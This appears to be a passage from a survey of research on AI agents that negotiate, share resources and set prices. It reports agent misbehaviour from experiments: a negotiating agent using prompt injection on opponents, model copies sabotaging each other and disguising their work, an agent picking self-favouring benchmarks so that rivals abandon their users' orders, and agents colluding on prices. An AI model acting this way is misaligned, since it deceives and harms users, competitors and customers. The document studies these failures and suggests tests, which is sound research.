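People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. An average near 4 could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other,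 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That difference isn't statistically significant, but a real preference could easily go undetected in a sample of 28.

The lack of complaints is still worrying, because participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. A real seller with a limit of 35 dollars would see only the 38 dollars and might be content. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much surplus an agent obtained.

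Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with self-selected participants. They were Anthropic employees who traded with colleagues and had 100 dollars of company money to spend. The marketplace wasn't especially competitive, and both models came from Anthropic. Firms that negotiate professionally would put more pressure on a weak agent, so the gap could be larger outside the pilot. It could also be smaller where items have a well-known market price, because there is less to negotiate.

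### Instructions and models

Some participants told their agents to be friendly, while others asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

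This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because participants chose their own instructions. Those who asked for a ruthless agent may also have owned different things from the others or valued them differently.

A second experiment compared instructions more directly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The French technology site Clubic reports 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

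According to Clubic, agents told to cooperate accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as those told to be ruthless. But the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku, a difference about six times as large.

Those scores use a ranking of the books that Claude inferred from the chat, which is only a rough guide to what the person wanted. Participants had also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic found that the agent's order matched the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the books that changed hands were typical, an agent that traded up by its own ranking would have made its principal worse off in 39% of trades. Better negotiation would not fix these errors in the ranking, and Anthropic likewise concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about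 their principals, and that the trading went well.

A similar problem occurred in Project Deal, where one agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned.

### When prompts do matter

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the contestants could compete only through their instructions. They practised on sample cases, got feedback from a preliminary round and had five days to refine their final prompts.

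Each agent then negotiated with every other agent in three cases. One was the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue. The others were a tenancy and a job offer, where both sides could gain by conceding on the issues they cared about less, as in the example of the bike with delivery. The results below are from the paper, which reports about 120,000 negotiations. Clubic, drawing on the Financial Times, gives a later figure of more than 180,000.

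The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how the other side felt about the negotiation and how many turns it took. They also had GPT-4.5, a larger model, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). One researcher checked a sample of the ratings.

Warm agents reached agreement more often in every type of case. In the tenancy and job cases, this earned them more points overall and created more joint value. But when a negotiation ended in a deal, they got less for themselves. Dominant agents got more from each completed deal, but the two sides together created less value. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so a prompt can ask for both.

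In the bike example, suppose the seller's agent gains 20 dollars by selling at 55 if it is warm, and 30 by selling at 65 if it is dominant. The dominant agent earns more on average only if it closes more than two thirds as many sales as the warm one. If the warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and the dominant one 50%, their average gains are 16 and 15 dollars. The buyer's average gain falls further, from 20 dollars with the warm agent to 7.50 with the dominant one.

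The overall winner prompted its agent to reason in writing, before it spoke, about its goals, its limits, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies. The prompt also included safeguards to keep this analysis private. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection to make opponents reveal their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction.

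Differences in the instructions may explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that instructions hardly matter. A participant in Project Deal might ask for hard bargaining in one sentence of an interview, while contestants spent days on prompts that could lay out a whole procedure. A weak model also probably gains more from being told to plan ahead than a model that already does so unprompted. Anthropic notes that its result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

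The competition doesn't establish that warmth caused the extra deals, because contestants who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. A tester could settle this by changing only the tone of one prompt and running both versions against the same opponents. The negotiations were also single encounters, so a dominant agent never had to face an opponent it had treated badly.

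### Choosing among several offers

A buyer's agent can also do better by collecting offers from other sellers. If it already has an offer of 50 dollars for an equivalent bike, its effective limit falls from 80 dollars to 50, and the bargaining range with the next seller shrinks to between 35 and 50 dollars.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents make such choices. At Microsoft, they built a simulated market in which assistants buy for customers and other agents sell for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant can search a directory, message businesses, receive offers and pay. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, and the assistant is told to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

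The customer's payoff is value × fit − price. Value is twice the average price of the items, and fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. For a meal that costs 15 dollars on average, a suitable restaurant at 13 dollars gives the customer 30 − 13 = 17. If the customer required outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the payoff is −13. The rule is harsh, since most people would still get something out of the meal, but it makes careless purchases easy to detect.

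When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses to each assistant, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. When the assistants had to write their own searches and work through pages of results, they did worse, though most still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

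Longer lists of results made the choices worse. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total payoff fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its figure is weak evidence of how well the model can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve the outcome.

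The assistants also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, which won 60% to 100% of the time across the models. The third offer rarely won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, but in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, the ratio was only 4.5, with the first offer winning 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's place in the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices.

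Taking the first offer can cost the buyer money only if some offers are better than others. Suppose sellers offer the bike at 65, 50 and 40 dollars, and the offers arrive in random order. A buyer's agent that always takes the first one pays 51.67 dollars on average, about 12 dollars more than an agent that waits for all three and takes the cheapest. The habit also weakens price competition between sellers. If the fastest offer wins at almost any price the buyer can afford, a seller gains more by responding faster than by lowering its price.

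A two-agent bargaining test would miss this fault, because it never gives the buyer's agent a second offer. A tester can detect the fault by making the best offer arrive first, second and third equally often and recording how often the agent picks it in each position. The models in the Microsoft study are a year or more old, and newer ones may well compare more offers before choosing. Instructing the agent to wait for a set number of offers might also help, although Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias reflects a deeper limitation in how these models make decisions over time.

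### Who gains from having an agent

People disagree about whether bargaining agents will help ordinary customers or leave them further behind. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), lists worsening inequality among the risks of an economy run by agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists writing for the National Bureau of Economic Research, argue that agents could greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and transacting, but that the results depend partly on how capable the agents are. Clubic reports that Vaccaro sees an opportunity for people who never had the time or money for a negotiator, but warns that agents could reinforce existing advantages if the wealthy get the best ones first.

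The two claims can both be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose a shop lists the bike at 75 dollars, and two customers, each willing to pay 80, pay the list price without haggling. Each gains 5 dollars. If one then gets a weak agent and pays 65, while the other gets a strong agent and pays 55, their gains rise to 15 and 25 dollars. Both customers are better off, but one now gains 10 dollars more than the other.

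The outcome is worse if agents replace a fixed price. Suppose the shop used to charge everybody 60, so each customer gained 20. Its new sales agent negotiates with each customer separately, and gets 70 from the weak agent and 55 from the strong one. The customer with the weak agent now gains only 10, half as much as before. Fixed prices protect people who bargain badly, and a shop has less reason to keep its prices fixed when every customer has an agent to negotiate.

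Household bills are the best case for wider access, because many firms already give discounts to customers who complain or threaten to leave. Those discounts go to people with the time and confidence to ask, and consumer agents have begun to ask on their users' behalf. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes how Meta's Muse noticed that its user's airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to ask for an extension. It predicts that customer-service departments will face very many agents seeking better deals. If that happens, firms may stop giving discounts to everyone who asks, and some of the early benefit would disappear.

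Access is already uneven. Clubic reports that OpenAI limits its dots agents to subscribers on certain paid plans, while Meta offers Muse free up to a usage limit. A test like Project Deal could show whether paid agents negotiate better, and by how much. Even if they do, the better agent may not be worth the money on small purchases. At a saving of 2.45 dollars per purchase, a buyer would need to make nine purchases a month to recover an extra 20 dollars in subscription fees. On rent or a salary, the same percentage advantage could pay for the subscription many times over, and people who can't afford it would lose the most.

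Skill in writing prompts could create another gap. The contestant whose prompt claimed the most value in the competition worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations. But a consumer group could publish a good negotiating prompt for anyone to copy, which it couldn't do with a better proprietary model.

The evidence for unequal outcomes is stronger than the evidence for wider access, partly because researchers have tested for unequal outcomes more directly. Project Deal compared people who had a strong agent with people who had a weak one, but it had no comparison group of people who traded for themselves. In that study, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that they valued it but doesn't show that they got better deals. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate against the agents, but that data collection was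 unfinished when they wrote the paper.

The widest gap may be between customers and firms, but none of these experiments measured it with real stakes. A firm can try two versions of its sales agent on thousands of customers and keep the one that earns more, while a customer negotiates an internet contract once a year. A useful test would give the firm a strong, well-tuned agent and compare customers who bargain for themselves, customers with a free agent and customers with an expensive one, all with the same limits. It should also include a fixed price as a fourth condition, since most shoppers would be giving up fixed prices to bargain.

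## Testing agents whose instructions clash or whose resources run short

A buyer's agent can reject an offer for a bike and end the negotiation, and the seller still has the bike. Agents that work on the same program or draw on the same supply can't separate so easily, because each one's actions change what the others can do. They can come into conflict when their instructions clash or when a shared resource runs short, and each problem needs its own test.

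Instructions clash when no outcome satisfies all of them. Suppose a couple each ask their own assistant to book Friday's dinner for both of them, one at a Thai restaurant and the other at an Italian one. However well the assistants negotiate, they can't follow both instructions, and the couple should decide which one to drop. A resource runs short when agents take more than it can supply, although restraint would usually leave enough for everyone, as in the restaurant game. Agents should usually stop and ask their users when instructions clash, but take less and carry on when they share a scarce resource.

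### Three rewrites of one program

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had conflicting tasks, each to rewrite the same program in a different language. The program was on a machine that all three could reach. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The copies stopped one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own work. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

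| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent ends the conflict by locking others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part any further |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | None of these happens within the four hours |

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With 120 runs, sampling error alone means the true figure for Mythos 5 could be between about 94% and 99.5%, so chance does not explain its lead over the older models.

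The lead may not carry over to other settings, though, because the agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, which gave them unusually direct ways to use force. The couple's assistants would have similar power if they shared a booking account, since each could cancel the other's reservation. Strangers' assistants on the web normally can't do this, so the experiment resembles a clash inside a company or household more than a meeting on the open web.

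### Why a clash looks like an attack

Each copy had only its own order and saw its work disappear. The couple's assistants would be in the same position. Suppose the Thai booking vanishes, and the assistant that made it initially assigns a probability of 90% to a fault on the site, 8% to another person's order and 2% to deliberate interference. It books again several times, and each booking vanishes. If a fault would erase all these bookings only 1% of the time, while either of the other causes would do so almost every time, the probabilities become about 8% for a fault, 73% for another person's order and 18% for interference.

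The repeated cancellations make a fault unlikely, but another order is still four times as likely as interference, because both would produce the same cancellations and so the evidence doesn't favour either. An agent that concludes it is under attack has gone beyond its evidence. If it retaliates with lockouts and disguised programs, which an ordinary colleague would rarely use, the other agent has good reason to suspect hostility. The other agent's response then seems to confirm the first agent's mistaken belief.

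Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals. Agents that stopped escalating recognised that the others had conflicting orders. In many of these runs they removed their harmful code, explained the clash and asked for a human to intervene.

Anderson suggests overeagerness as another cause. He expects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents so intent on finishing a task that subtle mistakes lead to conflict, even in settings meant to be cooperative. A tester could separate the two explanations by telling the agents at the start that others may have valid orders. If the sabotage then stops, the agents had misunderstood the situation, but if it continues, overeagerness is the more likely cause.

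### When a truce fails a principal

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest. Each built its version of the program, and they agreed to keep the one that performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents gave up their users' instructions.

The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed. If each user cares only about their own version, any one finished rewrite lies on the Pareto frontier, and by that standard the contest was better than an endless fight. But the agents chose which user would get their way, using a measure that one of them had picked for its own advantage. A user might have asked for TypeScript because their staff know how to maintain it, which a speed test would not measure.

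A high truce rate can therefore mean that agents have good judgement or that they are too willing to drop a task. Anderson considers the second possibility dangerous in itself, because agents that readily defer to a group's goals are more likely to collude on a large scale. He wants agents to stay focused on their assigned goals without taking extreme action to reach them.

A tester could tell the two apart by adding runs in which one of the three agents has no valid order. A sound agent would pause for a colleague with a valid order, but would report the agent without one instead of offering it a share of the decision. The tester should also record whether each user found out that an agent had abandoned their order.

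### Five agents and one lake

The best-known test of a shared resource is GovSim, short for "Governance of the Commons Simulation". In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five copies of one model a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chose how much to catch. The agents then learned what everyone had caught and could talk about it. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it collapsed for good. A full run lasted 12 months. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, used the same arithmetic.

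If the lake holds h tons of fish and the group catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), capped at 100 tons. The stock stays level or grows as long as x is at most h/2. From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, which gives every agent 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more.

Catching too much can still pay. Suppose one agent takes 30 tons while the others take 10. The remaining 30 tons grow to 60, and the group must limit its next catch to 10 tons, or 2 each, to refill the lake. The greedy agent gained 20 tons and then lost 8, so it is 12 ahead, while each of the others has lost 8. Every extra ton costs the group two tons the next month, but the agent that took it bears only its own share of that cost. With n agents that share the repair equally, its net gain is

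1 − 2/n

per extra ton. That is 0.6 tons with five agents and 0.98 with a hundred, so overuse becomes more tempting as the group grows. Like the restaurant game, this is a social dilemma. But restaurant tables are free again the next evening, whereas damage to the lake lasts until the agents repair it.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of its runs, and most models never did. Several models averaged exactly 20 tons per agent, which is each agent's equal share if the group empties the lake in the first month.

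Much of this failure came from poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch with no group to respond to, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Survival increased by an average of four months when each agent's memory included a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Conversation also helped, as overuse among the stronger models was about 22% higher when the agents couldn't talk.

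The researchers also added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after three months and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but this is a difference of only three runs in 15, too few to estimate the effect precisely. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

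### What newer models score

GovSim's original scores are now mainly of historical interest, and later studies changed the rules too much for a direct comparison. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The lake worked as before, but each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. Of 40 runs, 72.5% lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, and 52.5% did so without anyone dropping out for lack of fish. Several of these models were small, yet together they outlasted the best model of 2024. This suggests progress, although the changed rules may explain part of it.

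In other runs, the agents could also write binding rules in code and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. After Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons, the p-value was 0.21, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The agents did much worse when the lake shrank. In the hardest version, its capacity fell to 56 units, which allows a sustainable catch of 28. That feeds four agents at 7 units each, but not five. When agents could not make rules, only 20% of groups lasted 12 rounds, and an average of 0.45 agents survived. The usual outcome was far worse for the group than losing one member. Agents that could make rules often proposed removing someone, but across all versions only 1.6% of the proposals naming a specific agent to remove were passed.

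A reserve made a larger difference. When Rehm gave rule-making groups in the shrinking lake a shared treasury of 100 units, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of those eleven runs, all five agents were still there at the end. Testing at only one level of supply could therefore miss both how badly agents handle scarcity and how much a modest reserve helps.

Leadership can help too, depending on who leads. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, ran a six-round version with eight agents. When the researchers told the agents to be truthful, no leaderless GPT-4o group reached the end, while 63% of groups with elected leaders did. The two kinds of group also differed in their instructions, since only the election candidates were given personalities. With a permanent leader instructed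 to care about the group, 90% of runs reached the end, compared with none when the permanent leader had competitive instructions.

Agents that meet as strangers on the web have no monthly meeting at which to hold elections. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small recent model. The resource lasted just over three of the 12 rounds on average (26.5%). When the researchers asked each agent to predict the others' actions before choosing its own, the figure rose only to 32.2%, because an agent that expected the others to harvest treated this as a reason to harvest first.

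Yuan and colleagues got 85.2% with a different prompt. Each agent first determined whether everyone was drawing on the same supply, then worked out how to divide it among the whole group and took its own share. This works best when the agents reason alike, as copies tend to. Agents from different companies could each choose a reasonable division and still take shares that add up to more than the supply.

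### Requests that crowd one another out

Much of what agents share on the web is capacity, such as a server's ability to answer requests. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted without so many requests, so these numbers don't show how much useful work was lost.

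Two restaurant assistants could start the same race. Suppose a restaurant is full, both assistants are waiting for a cancellation, and the first to ask after a table opens gets it. An assistant's chance of getting the table is then roughly its share of all the requests. If both check once a minute, each has a 50% chance. If one starts checking 30 times a minute, its chance rises to 30/31, or 97%. If the other does the same, both are back at 50%, but the site now has to answer 60 requests a minute instead of 2. Anyone trying to book by hand may then find the site slow or unavailable.

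*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites. They took some of the sites down by accident, with traffic that resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server to make it unusable. The paper gives no traffic figures. These cases show that automated demand can exhaust a small site, but they provide little evidence of how much load users' assistants add, because the crawlers were gathering data for AI developers.

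Their own experiment simulated assistants that share a limited resource, such as an online service that slows down when too many programs use it. Three recent models were told to be either selfish or group-minded, and they wrote strategies and turned them into code. Simulated users copied the model and instruction of others who earned more. Total welfare settled at 91% when assistants met in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best. The lake calculation also predicts more overuse in larger groups. The simulation leaves out communication, reputation and any reason to choose an assistant other than its results, so the figures are more useful as a warning about group size than as a forecast.

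It is also easy to leave a shared limit out of an agent's instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a pool of credits for an online service, refilled daily. If nobody mentions conserving credits, an agent may overlook the need to do so while working on its task. If one owner tells their agent to conserve credits, agents without that instruction can quickly use what it leaves. A tester should therefore run the same task with and without an instruction to conserve, and include some runs where only one agent has it.

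### Whether more capable models fight less

The newer models in Anthropic's experiment made peace more often, but the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict. In some runs they later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The 98% figure describes only how runs ended, so it does not rule out considerable force earlier. Even a short lockout can be serious if the blocked agent handles payments or medical appointments. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action more quickly. Similarly, among the small networks in the Gathering experiments, the larger ones were better able to learn to attack.

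Experiments with shared resources also give mixed evidence on whether larger models or more reasoning help. Larger models generally did better in the original GovSim. In Rehm's shrinking lake, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, as much as the treasury did. But all eleven successful runs involved removing members, whereas the treasury usually kept the whole group together. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that overuse a shared energy supply, cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation and capable models failed even when coordinating required no sacrifice.

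Capability probably helps most when agents fail because they misunderstand the situation, for example by miscalculating a sustainable catch or mistaking a colleague's order for an attack, and less when an agent understands the situation but still gains by taking more. Anthropic's comparison can't isolate the effect of capability, because its newer models also had different training. Whatever the cause, a test should separately report the first use of force, the damage done before anyone reversed it, and the final settlement.

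### The person nobody asked

These experiments leave out the people who would normally step in. Three developers whose agents kept undoing one another's work would probably notice and agree on a language. Anthropic's agents often asked for a human once they understood the clash, but Anthropic does not describe any human replying. The clash may therefore have lasted longer in the experiment than it would inside a company.

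It is better evidence of how conflict between agents begins. The sabotage started soon after the agents noticed one another, and a user who is asleep or supervising dozens of agents may not answer for hours. A tester could add a simulated user who replies after a minute, after an hour or never, and record how often an agent asks the user before doing something it can't undo.

Conflicts between strangers' assistants are harder to resolve, because each diner can instruct only their own. Escalation would need a third party whose decision both diners accept. Assistants also make many decisions about shared resources too fast for anyone to approve each one. Willis and colleagues argue that users can realistically oversee only the general policy their agent follows. Even that oversight may not prevent the flood of requests. If a user is told that checking for a free table 30 times a minute could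 raise the chance of getting one from 50% to 97%, they have good reason to approve it.

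## Detecting collusion between agents that should compete

A truce is welcome when agents have been wrecking one another's work, but when they set prices for competing shops, it means that customers, whom none of the agents represents, pay more. Checking each agent's loyalty to its principal won't expose the problem, because each may be faithfully pursuing the higher profit its principal asked for.

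Agents can collude to keep prices high in two ways. In explicit collusion, they tell each other what they will charge or agree on who serves which customers. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages. Each agent sees the others' prices, expects them to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, and so keeps its own price high. Customers lose as much either way, but tacit collusion is harder to detect because it leaves no transcript as explicit collusion does, only a list of prices that can look a lot like ordinary competition.

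### Why a high price can hold

Economists often start with the Bertrand pricing game. Several sellers offer the same product and have the same production cost. Each names a price, and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers. In a single round, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, until the price is down to cost.

Suppose a product costs 10 dollars to supply, and customers buy 60 units a day at any price up to 20. A monopolist would charge 20 and earn 600 dollars a day. Three sellers who all charge 20 earn 200 each. One who charges 19.99 takes almost the whole 600, but only once if the others respond by selling at cost from then on. With n sellers, a monopoly profit of M and a discount factor of d, keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

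(M/n)/(1 − d) ≥ M, which means d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. It rises with the number of sellers because each seller's share of the profit shrinks while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

Frequent price changes make the threshold easier to reach. If agents reset prices daily and the market has a 1% chance of ending on any day, d is 0.99, which in theory is high enough to sustain collusion among 100 sellers. If rivals take k days to notice a price cut, the undercutter collects the full profit k times, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For three sellers and a delay of three days, d must be at least 0.87. A public price list that updates at once removes the delay, so it can help sellers sustain collusion even as it helps customers find the cheapest seller.

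As in the weekly restaurant game, a high d doesn't guarantee cooperation. The sellers still have to settle on one of many possible high prices, and a private conversation makes that much easier.

### Agents with and without a private channel

Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game. Each had the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

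That is clear evidence of explicit collusion. After Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which is harder to interpret. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but competing sellers in a Bertrand game also end up with equal prices. If the wholesale price were 10, four listings at 10.01 would suggest fierce competition, while four at 18 would suggest little competition. Anthropic reports neither the price levels nor the number of runs. Copies of one model may also pick the same price because they reason alike.

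### Prices that rise without a message

This worry predates language-model agents. Q-learning is an older, simpler method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will eventually earn. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that independent Q-learning programs in a Bertrand market can reach prices above the competitive level without communicating, though how stable those prices are depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

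The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) inferred from changes in pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. After adoption, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. A station without competitors has nobody to collude with, so this suggests the software weakened competition and didn't just help stations set better prices.

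Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so economists doubted that many firms would use it. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether they would also keep prices high. In each run, a separate GPT-4 agent set the price for each of two competing firms over 300 periods. Every period, each agent received its unit cost, its notes from the previous period, and up to 100 periods of data on both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. The agents weren't told the demand formula or that their competitor was a computer, and they could communicate only through their prices.

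Customers in this market don't all rush to the cheaper firm. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where e is about 2.718 and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The formula fixes the benchmarks against which to judge the agents:

| Situation | Firm's price | Units it sells | Its profit |
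|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the one-period Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 47 | 22.3 |
| Both firms at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 36 | 33.7 |
| Firm that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 62 | 41.2 |
| The rival it undercuts | 1.92 | 22 | 20.1 |

Customers are worse off in the second row than in the first. Those who still buy pay about 30% more, and total sales fall from 94 units to 73. Firms also have less incentive to undercut than in the pure Bertrand game, where two sellers offer identical products. A firm that undercuts gains 7.5 once, then loses 11.4 each period if its rival responds by returning to the Nash price for good. Keeping the higher price therefore requires a discount factor of only about 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the Bertrand game.

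Fish and colleagues tested two prompts in 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the agent's top priority, and neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The first prompt ended by repeating that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, while the second reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, agents with either prompt charged more than the Nash price. Agents with the first prompt charged substantially more than those with the second, sometimes exceeding even the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked directly, they also answered that a lower price sells more, so the second prompt's reminder changed the agents' focus without giving them new information.

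To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. Most of the sentences they found expressed a wish to avoid one, and about 60% came from agents with the first prompt. They then rewound the runs to early periods, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price. They ran 3,024 of these trials, covering every combination of three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 starting periods. The agents set substantially higher prices with the inserted sentence than without it, so concern about price wars in an agent's notes can cause high prices and doesn't just accompany them.

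It may not be the main cause, though. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences, or about one in 370, mentioned a price war. The agents' behaviour is more informative. On average they answered a price cut with a cut and a price rise with a rise, and the response faded over several periods. The response was stronger and lasted longer under the first prompt.

### How far the pricing result extends

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their GPT-4 findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning, for firms with unequal demand, for noisy markets and for competitors using different pricing algorithms. They found similar behaviour in auctions. The GPT-5.2 result matters because a newer model might have been expected to understand the game and undercut its competitors. These checks come from the same research group, which limits their value as a replication,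 but they make it unlikely that the result depends on one model's quirks.

*Institutional AI* describes related work from 2024 in which language-model firms chose how much of several goods to supply, rather than what to charge. Firms with persistent memory divided the market, each concentrating on particular goods, although they couldn't talk to one another. A tester who watches only for matching prices could miss this, because such firms may sell few of the same goods.

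The strongest reason for caution is that the market is so simple. Two firms face each other for 300 periods, no third firm can enter, and customers never change. Most web marketplaces have many more sellers, and one newcomer who doesn't collude can bring down a high price. Sellers there also use different models, which may be worse at predicting each other than copies of one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines collusion in markets of different language models.

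People also keep prices high without agreeing to. Fish and colleagues cite work by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured high prices, while those with weaker skills kept undercutting competitors and earned less. Replacing managers with capable agents might spread a habit that the more skilled managers already had. This comparison matters in practice because airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. However, these experiments don't include human sellers in the same market.

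### Cartels among vending machines

Fish and colleagues' agents could only set a price, but Andon Labs, a start-up, gives agents a whole business to run. Epoch AI's guide *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version of the start-up's benchmark, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of them adversarial. It starts with 500 dollars, and its score is its final balance.

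Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at one location. According to TechFeed, they can email one another, trade and transfer money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. The prompt used for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company.

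Reece (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of one episode. The agents all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. If every customer went to the cheapest of three machines, Sol would earn 64 cents on every bottle sold instead of 65 cents on a third of them, nearly three times as much. The cut would also have shown its competitors that they couldn't trust it to keep an agreement, possibly with much of the year left.

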